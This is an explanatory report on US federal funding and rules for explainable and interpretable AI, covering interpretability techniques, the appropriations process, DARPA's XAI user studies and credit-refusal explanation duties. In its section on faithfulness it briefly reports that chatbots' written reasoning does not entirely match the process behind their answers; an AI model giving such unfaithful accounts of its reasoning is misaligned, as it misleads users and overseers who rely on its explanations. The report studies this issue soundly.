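# US federal support for research on explainable and interpretable AI

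## What explainability and interpretability mean, and how Congress can support research on them

Research into how artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach their outputs is called explainable AI or interpretable AI. The United States government funds this research and, in a few fields, also requires companies to explain automated decisions. The three most important agencies for this research are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military; the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computer science at universities; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress decides what these agencies may do and how much they may spend.

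### Why a trained network is hard to read

A conventional program consists of rules that somebody wrote. A bank's program might refuse any loan whose repayments exceed 40% of the applicant's income, and anyone who reads the code can find that rule. A neural network, the kind of system behind current chatbots and image classifiers, is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answers on. During training, software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The network's abilities are therefore stored in its weights, which number in the billions in a large language model, rather than in written rules that a person could look up. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the field, *Open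 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

Anyone who has the model's file can print every weight, but the weights aren't labeled with what they do. Many neurons, the units that make up a layer, respond to several unrelated things, not to one thing each as early researchers hoped. A leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, provided that few features are active at once. Each feature is then spread across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features.

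Networks can also learn strange methods. Sharkey and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only after analysing the network's internal workings.

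### Five terms

Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a system's output in terms that a given person can use. For example, "your debts are too high for your income" is useful to a refused borrower but not much use to an engineer looking for a fault. Interpretability is the degree to which people can accurately understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336), a U.S. Senate bill, defines it similarly. A bank could give every applicant a usable reason even if nobody at the bank understood the model.

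An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computed. Suppose a lending model relied on the applicant's postcode, and separate software produced the sentence about debts. The sentence would seem sensible to the applicant but would be false. Chatbots that write out their reasoning have the same problem, because experiments have found that the written steps do not entirely match the process behind the answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review, lists separating real computation from "human-imposed narratives" as one of the field's key challenges and reports that researchers have no accepted measure of faithfulness.

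Mechanistic interpretability research traces a model's behaviour to specific computations inside it and tests that explanation by intervening on those computations. Sharkey and colleagues say it aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, whereas much of the earlier work aimed to explain why a model made one particular decision. The distinction is not sharp because, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

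Transparency is different from explainability and interpretability. It covers what a developer discloses in published documents about training data, intended uses and test results. One group in NIST's AI consortium, a body of outside organisations that work with the agency, is writing standard templates for these documents, ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. A developer could complete a template for a model that nobody understands. Publishing all the model's weights would not help people understand it much either, for the reasons above.

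Federal documents do not use these terms consistently. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk framework published in 2023, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. NIST associates explainability with "how" a decision was made, interpretability with "why", and transparency with "what happened". This distinction follows *Psychological foundations of explainability and interpretability in artificial intelligence*, a 2021 NIST paper that drew on experiments about how people understand numbers. "Interpretability" in the Senate bill is therefore closer to NIST's "explainability" than to NIST's "interpretability".

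### The main tools

An attribution method scores how much each input contributed to an output. The crudest method changes one input at a time, such as income, debts, or years in the job, and records how far the output moves. Gradient-based methods calculate how fast the output would change if each input moved by a tiny amount. Methods based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs. The scores are easy to show to a user, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Gradients describe the effect of small changes and can be inaccurate for large ones, while deleting inputs gives the model data unlike anything it was trained on. Some gradient methods have produced scores that did not depend on the model.

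A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network calculates for a particular input. To build a probe for the past tense, for example, they label thousands of sentences as past or not past, run them through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that layer. Probing alone cannot establish whether the network uses the information, because a probe detects correlations.

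Probes find only the concepts that a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break activations into many separate features, needs no labels. It expands the activations of one layer into a much longer list of features, then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalises two things together:

total penalty = rebuilding error + λ × feature activity

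λ sets how strongly training favours having few active features over making an exact copy. Researchers then name a feature based on the inputs that activate it most, though the name is still a hypothesis at that point.

Autoencoders rebuild a model's activations imperfectly. When researchers replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts did.

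### One intervention, worked through

In a causal intervention, the researcher changes something inside the network and observes what happens to the output. The most common form, activation patching, needs two prompts and three runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is Paris, and "The Colosseum is in". Suppose a researcher picks a vaguer second prompt, "The Old Tower is in". The numbers that follow are invented.

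1. In the intact run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in". Its score for Paris is 3.0 higher than its score for Rome, which makes Paris about 20 times as probable. The researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Old Tower is in". Paris leads by only 0.4, or about 1.5 times as probable.
3. In the patched run, the model receives "The Old Tower is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activations with those saved from the intact run. The lead rises to 2.6.

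Corrupting the prompt reduced the lead by 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6 points, which coincidentally equals the patched lead. Restoring the component brought back 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2 points.

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted) = 2.2 / 2.6 ≈ 85%

A score of 1 means the patched model behaves as it does in the intact run, and a score of 0 means it behaves as it does in the corrupted run. Scores can fall outside that range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for a similar formula.

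This result is evidence of causation, which a probe cannot provide. For this pair of prompts, restoring the component's activations was enough to bring back most of the preference for Paris, but the component may not be necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient, while testing whether it is necessary requires copying corrupted activations into the intact run to see what breaks. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging one changes nothing. Real models contain such backups, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of what the damaged part had contributed.

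The 85% also doesn't show where the fact is stored, because a component late in the network may only relay an answer that earlier layers computed from the words "Eiffel Tower". The percentages for different components need not add up to 100, since an early component and the later one it feeds could each recover 85%.

The choice of prompts also limits the finding. The answer to both prompts is a place, so any part of the model that detects questions about places works the same way in both runs, and the patch cannot reveal it. Paris's lead over Rome may also widen only because Rome's score falls, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual scores. A patch can also push a model into internal states that it would never reach on its own. The paper *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, associates this risk especially with overwriting activations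 with zeros.

Researchers still use this technique routinely. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches damaged and undamaged positions separately at every layer to follow how language models recover from corrupted input. A grant reviewer who reads that a component "accounts for 85%" of a behaviour should ask which prompts were used, in which direction the patching was done, and what happened to the individual scores.

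### From authorisation to award

An authorisation is a law that permits a programme and may set a spending ceiling, while an appropriation is a law that provides the money. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, written for Congress's research service, explains that an authorisation by itself funds nothing, and that Congress may later appropriate less than the authorised sum or nothing. This holds even where the authorising law contains the words "not less than". Section 6 of the U.S. Senate bill mentioned above is titled "Appropriations", but its text authorises $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030 without appropriating it.

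An authorisation can also name a research subject. A Senate proposal of July 2025, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have directed an agency head to start research on the "mechanistic interpretability" of AI models. Agencies often don't need such an instruction. House and Senate rules require Congress to authorise spending before appropriating money, but members can waive those rules, and money appropriated without a specific authorisation is still valid. A general statute that gives an agency its functions also normally counts as authorisation, so NSF can fund a study of neural networks from its general research funds although no law mentions the topic. If Congress imposes a duty and provides no money for it, the agency still has the duty but generally may not use funds that Congress gave for something else.

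Regular appropriations cover one fiscal year, which starts on October 1. When Congress misses that date, it passes a continuing resolution, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes as temporary funding in the absence of regular appropriations. As of early December 2026, a continuing resolution funds the government at largely 2026 levels until December 11. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills for 2027 and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), by the law firm Akin. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on December 3 that the White House budget office had since sent Congress a list of exceptions for an extension through March 31. Continuing resolutions generally bar new programmes unless Congress writes in an exception, so a new interpretability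 programme that depended on 2027 money would probably have to wait.

After enactment, the budget office makes the funds available to the agency, which then awards them, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding*. Before making awards, the agency normally publishes a solicitation, a public call that describes the problem, who may apply and how reviewers will judge proposals. The agency commits to pay when it makes the award, and the payments may then run over several years.

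In a hypothetical programme, Congress authorises $50 million over five years and appropriates $8 million for the first year. The agency awards $6 million of that, and laboratories have spent $1 million by December. Any of these four sums could appear in a press release as the programme's funding. Congress also tends to appropriate money in lump sums and does not have to divide it as the authorising laws do, so the budget may not show how much interpretability research received.

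Searching for solicitations is now also harder because agencies use different terms for AI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents (the order's text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Statutes keep the old term. NIST's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI".

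### The instruments

A grant supports a project that researchers have proposed to an agency. The researchers owe the agency honest work and reports, but no particular result, so grants suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. The terms of grants may change soon. According to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the budget office has proposed new rules for federal financial assistance, but the continuing resolution prevents it from putting them into effect before December 11.

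Under a research contract, the government buys work it has specified, sets milestones and can stop paying when a team misses them. That gives officials more control but requires them to know in advance what they want built.

In a prize competition, the agency awards prize money only for results that meet published criteria, and entrants must finance their own work until they win. Agencies already have general authority to hold such contests under the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980. Interpretability prizes are hard to judge because judges must be able to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

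Standards work costs little compared with research budgets, and most of the money goes to staff and meetings. NIST officials work with companies and universities to agree on definitions, test methods and document templates, which firms may adopt voluntarily. The resulting standards can provide a shared definition of "interpretable" for grant reports and prize rules, but they can only specify measurements that researchers have already invented.

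Congress can also create demand for explanation tools, at little cost to the Treasury, by requiring private parties to explain their decisions. A lender that uses AI and must give reasons for refusing a loan becomes a customer for these tools. Wiley Connect's *Can AI Explain Itself?* cites credit decisions as one area where US law already requires explanations. However, the demand is for explanations that satisfy the law, and these need not accurately describe how the AI reached its decision.

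### Bills that lapse in January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. To revive a bill, a member must reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it gets a new number and goes back to committee, even if one chamber had already passed it. Before January 3, the only realistic way to pass a stalled bill is to attach its text to a larger bill that Congress feels bound to pass, such as a spending bill or the annual defence authorisation bill, which was still unfinished on December 3. Programmes that Congress has already authorised, money it has appropriated and awards that agencies have made do not lapse with the bills and continue on their own terms.

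## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

The Explainable AI (XAI) programme is the only large federal programme on this subject to have ended. DARPA announced it in August 2016 and launched it in May 2017, and Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, gives 2021 as its final year. Its managers wanted to know whether people who rely on an AI system make better decisions when the system gives them reasons, so the teams had to test their explanations on people as well as build them.

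### Goal, teams and money

When DARPA planned the programme, the most accurate learning methods seemed to be the hardest to understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, showed this trade-off in a chart, with neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests, at the readable but less accurate end. Gunning marked the chart's explainability scale "notional", so the trade-off was assumed rather than measured. DARPA's stated goal was to create new techniques that would make models easier to explain while keeping their accuracy high.

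Bidders could pursue the goal in several ways. One was to change how a neural network learns, so that its internal parts match concepts people recognise. A team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN matched neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, which the system could cite as its reasons for answering "bicycle". Other teams built models with a readable structure from the start, such as diagrams of cause and effect. A team could also leave the original model unchanged, experiment with its inputs and outputs, and fit a simpler model to imitate it.

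The test problems came from two areas of military work. In data analysis, software searches large collections of video, images and text and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to identify and discard the false alarms. In autonomy, an operator has to decide which missions to give a drone or similar machine that learned its behaviour in simulation.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 overview by Gunning and Aha, lists 11 development teams. Five worked on data analysis, three on autonomy and three on both. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. Phase 1 lasted 18 months, and the teams gave demonstrations on problems they had mostly chosen themselves. Phase 2 was to last 30 months and include further evaluations and the delivery of software. Gunning had planned to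 give all teams common test problems in Phase 2, but their published studies used many different tasks, so the results do not rank the methods.

DARPA's plans are easier to trace than its spending. Gunning told bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. Eleven teams at those rates would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, but this estimate is based on planned costs, not recorded awards. Michigan Technological University, a member of the psychology team, had a project worth $255,000 over four years, according to its *DARPA Research Mentioned in AI Magazine Article* (2019).

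### How to measure an explanation

Gunning and Aha argued that no automatic score could show whether an explanation worked, because its value depends on what it does for the user. The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, prepared an evaluation framework with help from IHMC. Suppose software flags a video clip as "two trucks loading" and gives its reasons, and an analyst then decides whether to report the clip. The evaluator can measure four things:

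1. User satisfaction. Analysts rate how clear and how useful the explanation was.
2. The user's mental model, meaning the analyst's own picture of how the system works. Analysts predict what the system will do with new clips, or where it will fail.
3. The performance of person and system together. The evaluator counts how many clips the analysts judge correctly and how long they take.
4. Appropriate trust. The evaluator checks whether analysts accept the system's answer when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

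DARPA offered "extra credit" for systems whose mistakes users could find and correct.

IHMC's psychologists connected the measures by hypothesising that a good explanation improves the user's mental model, that a better mental model improves performance, and that this experience leads to appropriate trust. A user can like an explanation and learn nothing from it, so satisfaction alone is weak evidence that an explanation works.

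Evaluators can mismeasure users' trust in a system if they count only how often users agree with it. Suppose a system answers 20 yes-or-no questions and gets 16 right. One user accepts the 16 correct answers and rejects the four wrong ones, making 20 correct decisions. Another accepts all four wrong answers and rejects four correct ones, making only 12 correct decisions. Both users agree with the system 16 times.

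The framework also specified what to compare. Participants would use the explainable system with its explanations switched off, with some of them, or with all of them. A control condition would use the best conventional system available. These invented figures show why the control matters:

| Condition | Accuracy of the system alone | Correct decisions by users |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional system | 90% | 88% |
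| Explainable system, explanations off | 85% | 82% |
| Explainable system, some explanations | 85% | 84% |
| Explainable system, all explanations | 85% | 87% |

Explanations raise the users' score by five points here, from 82% to 87%. The users would still have done slightly better with the conventional system, because the explainable model is five points less accurate. None of the user studies described below included a conventional system for comparison, so they can show how much an explanation helped, but not whether it made up for any accuracy lost by using an explainable model.

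### True and false explanations

The programme's clearest evidence that faithfulness matters comes from Nourani, Roy and colleagues' *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020). They recruited 160 online workers to answer yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate, and divided them into four groups of 40. One group worked without AI. Another saw only the AI's answers, which were right for 16 of the 20 questions. A third saw the same answers with true explanations, which marked the relevant parts of the video and scored the actions, objects and places the system had detected. The last group saw the same answers with explanations taken from other questions.

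People with true explanations made fewer errors and worked faster than people who saw only the AI's answers. The answers alone gave no significant advantage over working without AI. People with false explanations made more errors than those with no explanations. They worked quickly and often rejected correct answers, so the extra errors came from trusting the AI too little.

These false explanations were easy to doubt because they pointed to irrelevant moments in the video. A false explanation that fits the answer could have the opposite effect, but this experiment did not test one. In other experiments, even empty or randomly generated explanations increased people's trust in an AI's predictions, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies. The survey also covers a study in which explanations made data scientists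 overconfident that a model was ready for use.

Nourani and colleagues also asked participants to predict the system's answers to 20 new questions. Neither true nor false explanations made a significant difference. Participants had learned to judge individual answers without learning much about how the system worked, which the researchers attributed partly to the short session.

The same system provides a little evidence on how explainability affects accuracy. It combined a neural network that labelled each video frame with a probabilistic model that combined the labels over time and produced the explanations. Together they scored 0.869 on a measure of overlap with the true labels, against 0.861 for the network alone, so adding the explainable layer did not reduce accuracy in this case. However, the explanations described the probabilistic model, and the neural network remained as opaque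 as before.

### Predicting when a system will fail

Two studies of systems that answer questions about photographs reached different results. One was *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), a Georgia Tech study with DARPA among its several funders. In it, 280 online workers predicted either whether a system would answer correctly or exactly what it would answer. Workers who learned the true result after each of 50 practice questions later predicted the exact answer 51% of the time, against 21% for workers without that feedback. Explanations, in the form of heat maps over the image or bars showing the system's confidence, produced no significant improvement with or without the practice.

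In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Alipour, Schulze and colleagues from the programme's SRI International team ran a similar test with 90 participants in six groups of 15. The explanations were heat maps, outlines of objects, written descriptions and combinations of these. Participants who saw explanations predicted more accurately whether the system would be right. The improvement was statistically significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061).

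That pattern is useful if it holds, because a warning matters most when the system is about to fail. But the statistics may overstate the certainty. Fifteen people made all 4,124 predictions in the control group, and one person's predictions tend to resemble each other, so a test that treats every prediction as independent overstates the amount of evidence. The two studies also used different systems, questions and explanations, so it is hard to tell which difference produced the conflicting results.

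### More explanation is not always better

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University built a simple game for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), in which an AI agent controls a tank and chooses one of four targets. They recruited 124 people with no training in AI. One group saw heat maps of the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A second saw bars showing how many points the agent expected to gain or lose for different reasons, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

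Participants first predicted each of 14 decisions, then described in writing how they thought the agent worked. Only the group given both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent: it predicted penalties for attacking its own side even where it would never do so, because it had learned its estimates while still making random moves. Eight participants noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the bars.

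The prediction results were less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. At three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. Some participants with both tried to account for everything on the screen when a simple rule, such as "attack the weakest enemy", would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

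The same laboratory later concentrated on how people use explanations. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) adapted the US Army's after-action review, a structured discussion of what should have happened, what did happen and why. Participants predicted an agent's next moves in a strategy game, watched the moves, studied the explanation and wrote down what they would change. They reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations but no set procedure. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and more of their reports were correct as a share of the total.

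Both groups had the same explanations, so the difference between their results came from the procedure. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed. Dodge and colleagues concluded that designers should treat explaining an AI system as a form of teaching, with exercises, instead of just giving users an explanation.

### When there is nothing sensible to explain

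*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a different problem, encountered by a team led by the company Charles River Analytics. The team had trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar well enough to finish most or all of the first level. The agent appeared to dodge enemies by turning into side streets at the last moment. The researchers wanted to explain such moves by changing one thing in the game, such as removing an enemy, and recording whether the agent acted differently.

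The explanations made no sense. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was the agent, not their software. The agent's score collapsed when they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited or moved the player. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had learned no general rule. A persuasive story about dodging enemies would have been false, and the failed explanations helped reveal that the agent was unreliable outside familiar conditions.

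The team's final study used a small battle in the game StarCraft II, in which participants could hand half of their soldiers to an AI helper. The researchers planted faults in the helper, one of which made it stop shooting when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants played alone, then with the helper, then again after studying explanations of its actions. Their understanding and scores improved after they studied the explanations, and the researchers found no significant improvement before that. Some participants moved their own soldiers to lure enemies out of the area where the helper would fail. Druce and colleagues do not give the number of participants in this account.

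Participants did not readily accept the explanations. Some gave up on the helper after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way, or said the helper was "scared" of large enemies. The researchers needed a guided tutorial and sharply contrasting examples to correct these ideas. An explanation that works after an hour of coaching may be much less useful to a busy analyst who sees it for a few seconds.

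### What the programme left behind

Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek published a retrospective in 2021. They concluded that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. The effort of reading an explanation could also cancel its benefit. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and no single method suited every user and task. The studies above broadly support these conclusions, but they give little reason to expect that adding an explanation to a system will by itself improve the decisions people make with it.

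Gunning's 2016 plan required the teams to deliver software libraries at the end of the programme. The software company Kitware gathered much of the code, along with papers and data, into a public collection called the Explainable AI Toolkit. The programme also produced methods that do not depend on any particular model, including IHMC's measures for judging explanations and Oregon State's review procedure. Researchers can apply both to newer systems, whereas software written for a 2018 image classifier soon becomes outdated.

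No one knows how much of this the programme caused. Economists call the part of a result that would not have happened without public money "additionality". To estimate it, DARPA would have needed a comparison, such as the later work of similar teams that applied but did not get funding. The field was already growing when the programme began. LIME, a widely used tool that explains a model by testing small variations of its input, dates from 2016, and Gunning and Aha cite it as one of the techniques that inspired the programme. The Georgia Tech study also had money from NSF, Google, Amazon and Siemens, so even a single paper is hard to credit to DARPA. Anyone who assesses AI Forge, the federal programme of 2026, will face the same difficulty.

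The effect on military work is just as uncertain. Most participants in these experiments were online workers, students and video game players, not intelligence analysts or drone operators. Experts know more about the task but have less time and more to lose from a mistake, so their results could be better or worse.

### What carries over to language models

The programme mostly predates large language models, and it ended before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its teams mainly explained image classifiers, game-playing agents and systems that answered questions about pictures. The systems in the two prediction studies chose from fixed lists of 1,000 and 3,000 answers. A heat map can show which part of a photograph influenced one of those answers, but it is much less useful for explaining several pages of chatbot text, in which each word depends on many earlier ones.

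*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the programme as largely concerned with explaining individual decisions after the fact. Raytheon BBN's work on labelling neurons was a step towards mechanistic interpretability, but most of the programme's tools were not.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the whole field confuses correlation with causation, and that tools such as LIME can highlight inputs that have no statistical relationship with the outcome. The criticism is fair for many attribution methods but less so for the Charles River experiments, in which researchers changed one condition and recorded the agent's response. Activation patching uses the same approach, but changes the inside of the model rather than the game.

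The programme's findings about people have held up better than its software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes continuing evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount contrary information, and its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A developer who claims that a chatbot's explanations help users should therefore measure the users' decisions, including when the chatbot is wrong.

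None of the framework's four measures directly tests whether an explanation is faithful. Nourani's participants could see that a false explanation pointed to the wrong part of a video, but readers are less likely to notice when a chatbot's written reasons are unfaithful, and may rate them highly. Researchers could test faithfulness by planting faults, as Charles River did. They would then know the true cause of a failure and could check whether the explanation identifies it.

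## Federal rules that require an explanation: credit, medical software and proposed duties

DARPA paid researchers to develop methods for explaining AI decisions. Congress has required consumer lenders to explain their decisions since the 1970s, long before anyone used neural networks to judge loan applications. It also exempts some medical software from regulation if doctors can check the basis of the software's advice.

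### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. Under amendments passed in 1976, a lender that refuses a loan, closes an account or declines to raise a credit limit must also send the applicant a written statement of specific reasons or explain how to get one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the detailed rules under the Act, wrote in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this requirement is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants improve their finances or correct mistakes in their files.

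The detailed rules are called Regulation B. Under them, the statement must be specific and must give the principal reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal policy or tell applicants that their score was too low. The official comments on the regulation, in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, settle several points that matter for AI:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
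- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

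The accuracy requirement is strict, as one mortgage refusal shows. A bank turned down a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and a steady income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. In response to a banker's question about the case, ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) advised against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, since the current income was sufficient, and against "immigration status", since that was not the reason. It suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". The bank's staff already knew why they had refused the loan, but a lender that uses a neural network may have to find out the reason before it can choose the wording.

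### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

The CFPB addressed that problem in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. In the 2022 circular, it concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal whatever technology they use. A lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from doing so, and failing to understand its own model is not a defence.

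In a footnote, the CFPB also addressed "post-hoc" methods, which some lenders use to produce an explanation after the model has made its decision. It pointed out that these explanations only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation (in this report's terms, check its faithfulness), which the CFPB said may be impossible for less interpretable models.

The second circular concerned the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using AI may not rely on this checklist when its reasons are inaccurate or not specific enough. The law firm Cooley noted in *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) that the circular also ruled out overly broad reasons.

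The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawals left the Act, Regulation B and the official comments in place, and these already contained most of what the circulars said. For example, an appendix to the regulation states that a lender does not comply by checking the closest reason on the form if that reason was not a factor it actually used. The loss of the footnote on validation matters more because the comments on notices do not mention explanation software, although a lawyer can still argue that "accurately describe" implies some check on it.

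The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, in a rule published on April 22, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule ends liability under the regulation for "disparate impact", meaning practices that treat everyone alike on paper but disproportionately harm a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the notices.

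The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to challenge it on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) confirmed in November that the amended regulation was still in effect. The lawsuit contests the three changes, so the duty to give reasons should survive whichever side wins.

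The new rule could still weaken the demand for explanation tools. Liability for disparate impact gave lenders a reason to check whether their models were using postcodes as a stand-in for race, even if no applicant asked, and the amended regulation reduces that incentive. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that ECOA protects lenders who followed an official rule or interpretation in good faith, even if a court later finds it invalid. A later court defeat for the CFPB therefore might not make lenders liable for past decisions.

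### One refusal, two sets of reasons

The official comments describe two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons but do not require lenders to use any particular method. Both were designed for traditional scoring systems, which award points for each factor and add them up. The lender compares the applicant either with people who barely passed or with everyone who applied, and the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that group's average.

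Suppose the pass mark is 130 points and an applicant scores 100. All the figures are invented.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 25 |
| Debts relative to income | 20 | 38 | 18 | 42 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 23 | 8 | 36 | 21 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 30 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
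| Total | 100 | 131 | 31 | 170 | 70 |

The shortfalls are simple attribution scores, because they divide the applicant's total shortfall among the factors. If the lender gives two reasons, they are "debts" and "length of credit history" when the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, and "payment history" and "debts" when the comparison is with all applicants. The choice of comparison group therefore determines whether payment history is the most important reason or is absent from the notice.

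Both calculations are correct, but one compares the applicant with people who barely qualified for a loan and the other with the typical applicant. Lenders may not leave out a principal reason, but that rule doesn't determine which comparison is right, because the lender's choice of method determines which reasons count as principal.

A neural network makes the choice harder because it does not score each factor separately. One factor may matter only when another is present. Suppose a model gives every applicant a basic risk score of 10, and the lender refuses anyone above 35. The model adds 20 points for recent late payments and 30 points for having both high debts and a short credit history, but nothing for either of those two alone. An applicant with all three problems scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, and the lender refuses the loan.

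The simplest attribution method removes one problem at a time:

- Without the high debts, the score falls by 30 to 30, and the lender approves the loan.
- Without the short credit history, the score also falls by 30 to 30, and the lender approves the loan.
- Without the late payments, the score falls by 20 to 40, and the lender still refuses.

This method ranks debts and credit history equal first, with 30 points each, and late payments last, with 20.

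Shapley values give a different ranking. To calculate them, the lender's software starts with a clean application, adds the three problems one at a time, and averages each problem's effect over every possible order. Late payments add 20 points in every order, so their value is 20. High debts add 30 points if the short credit history is already there and nothing otherwise. Credit history comes before debts in half of the orders, so the value for debts is 15. The value for credit history is also 15, by the same reasoning. Late payments now rank first, although they are the only problem whose removal would not have changed the decision.

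A lender that names only the top reason could therefore lead the applicant to fix something that would not have got them the loan. The comments accept other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two methods described, but this test is hard to apply to a model that does not assign points to each factor.

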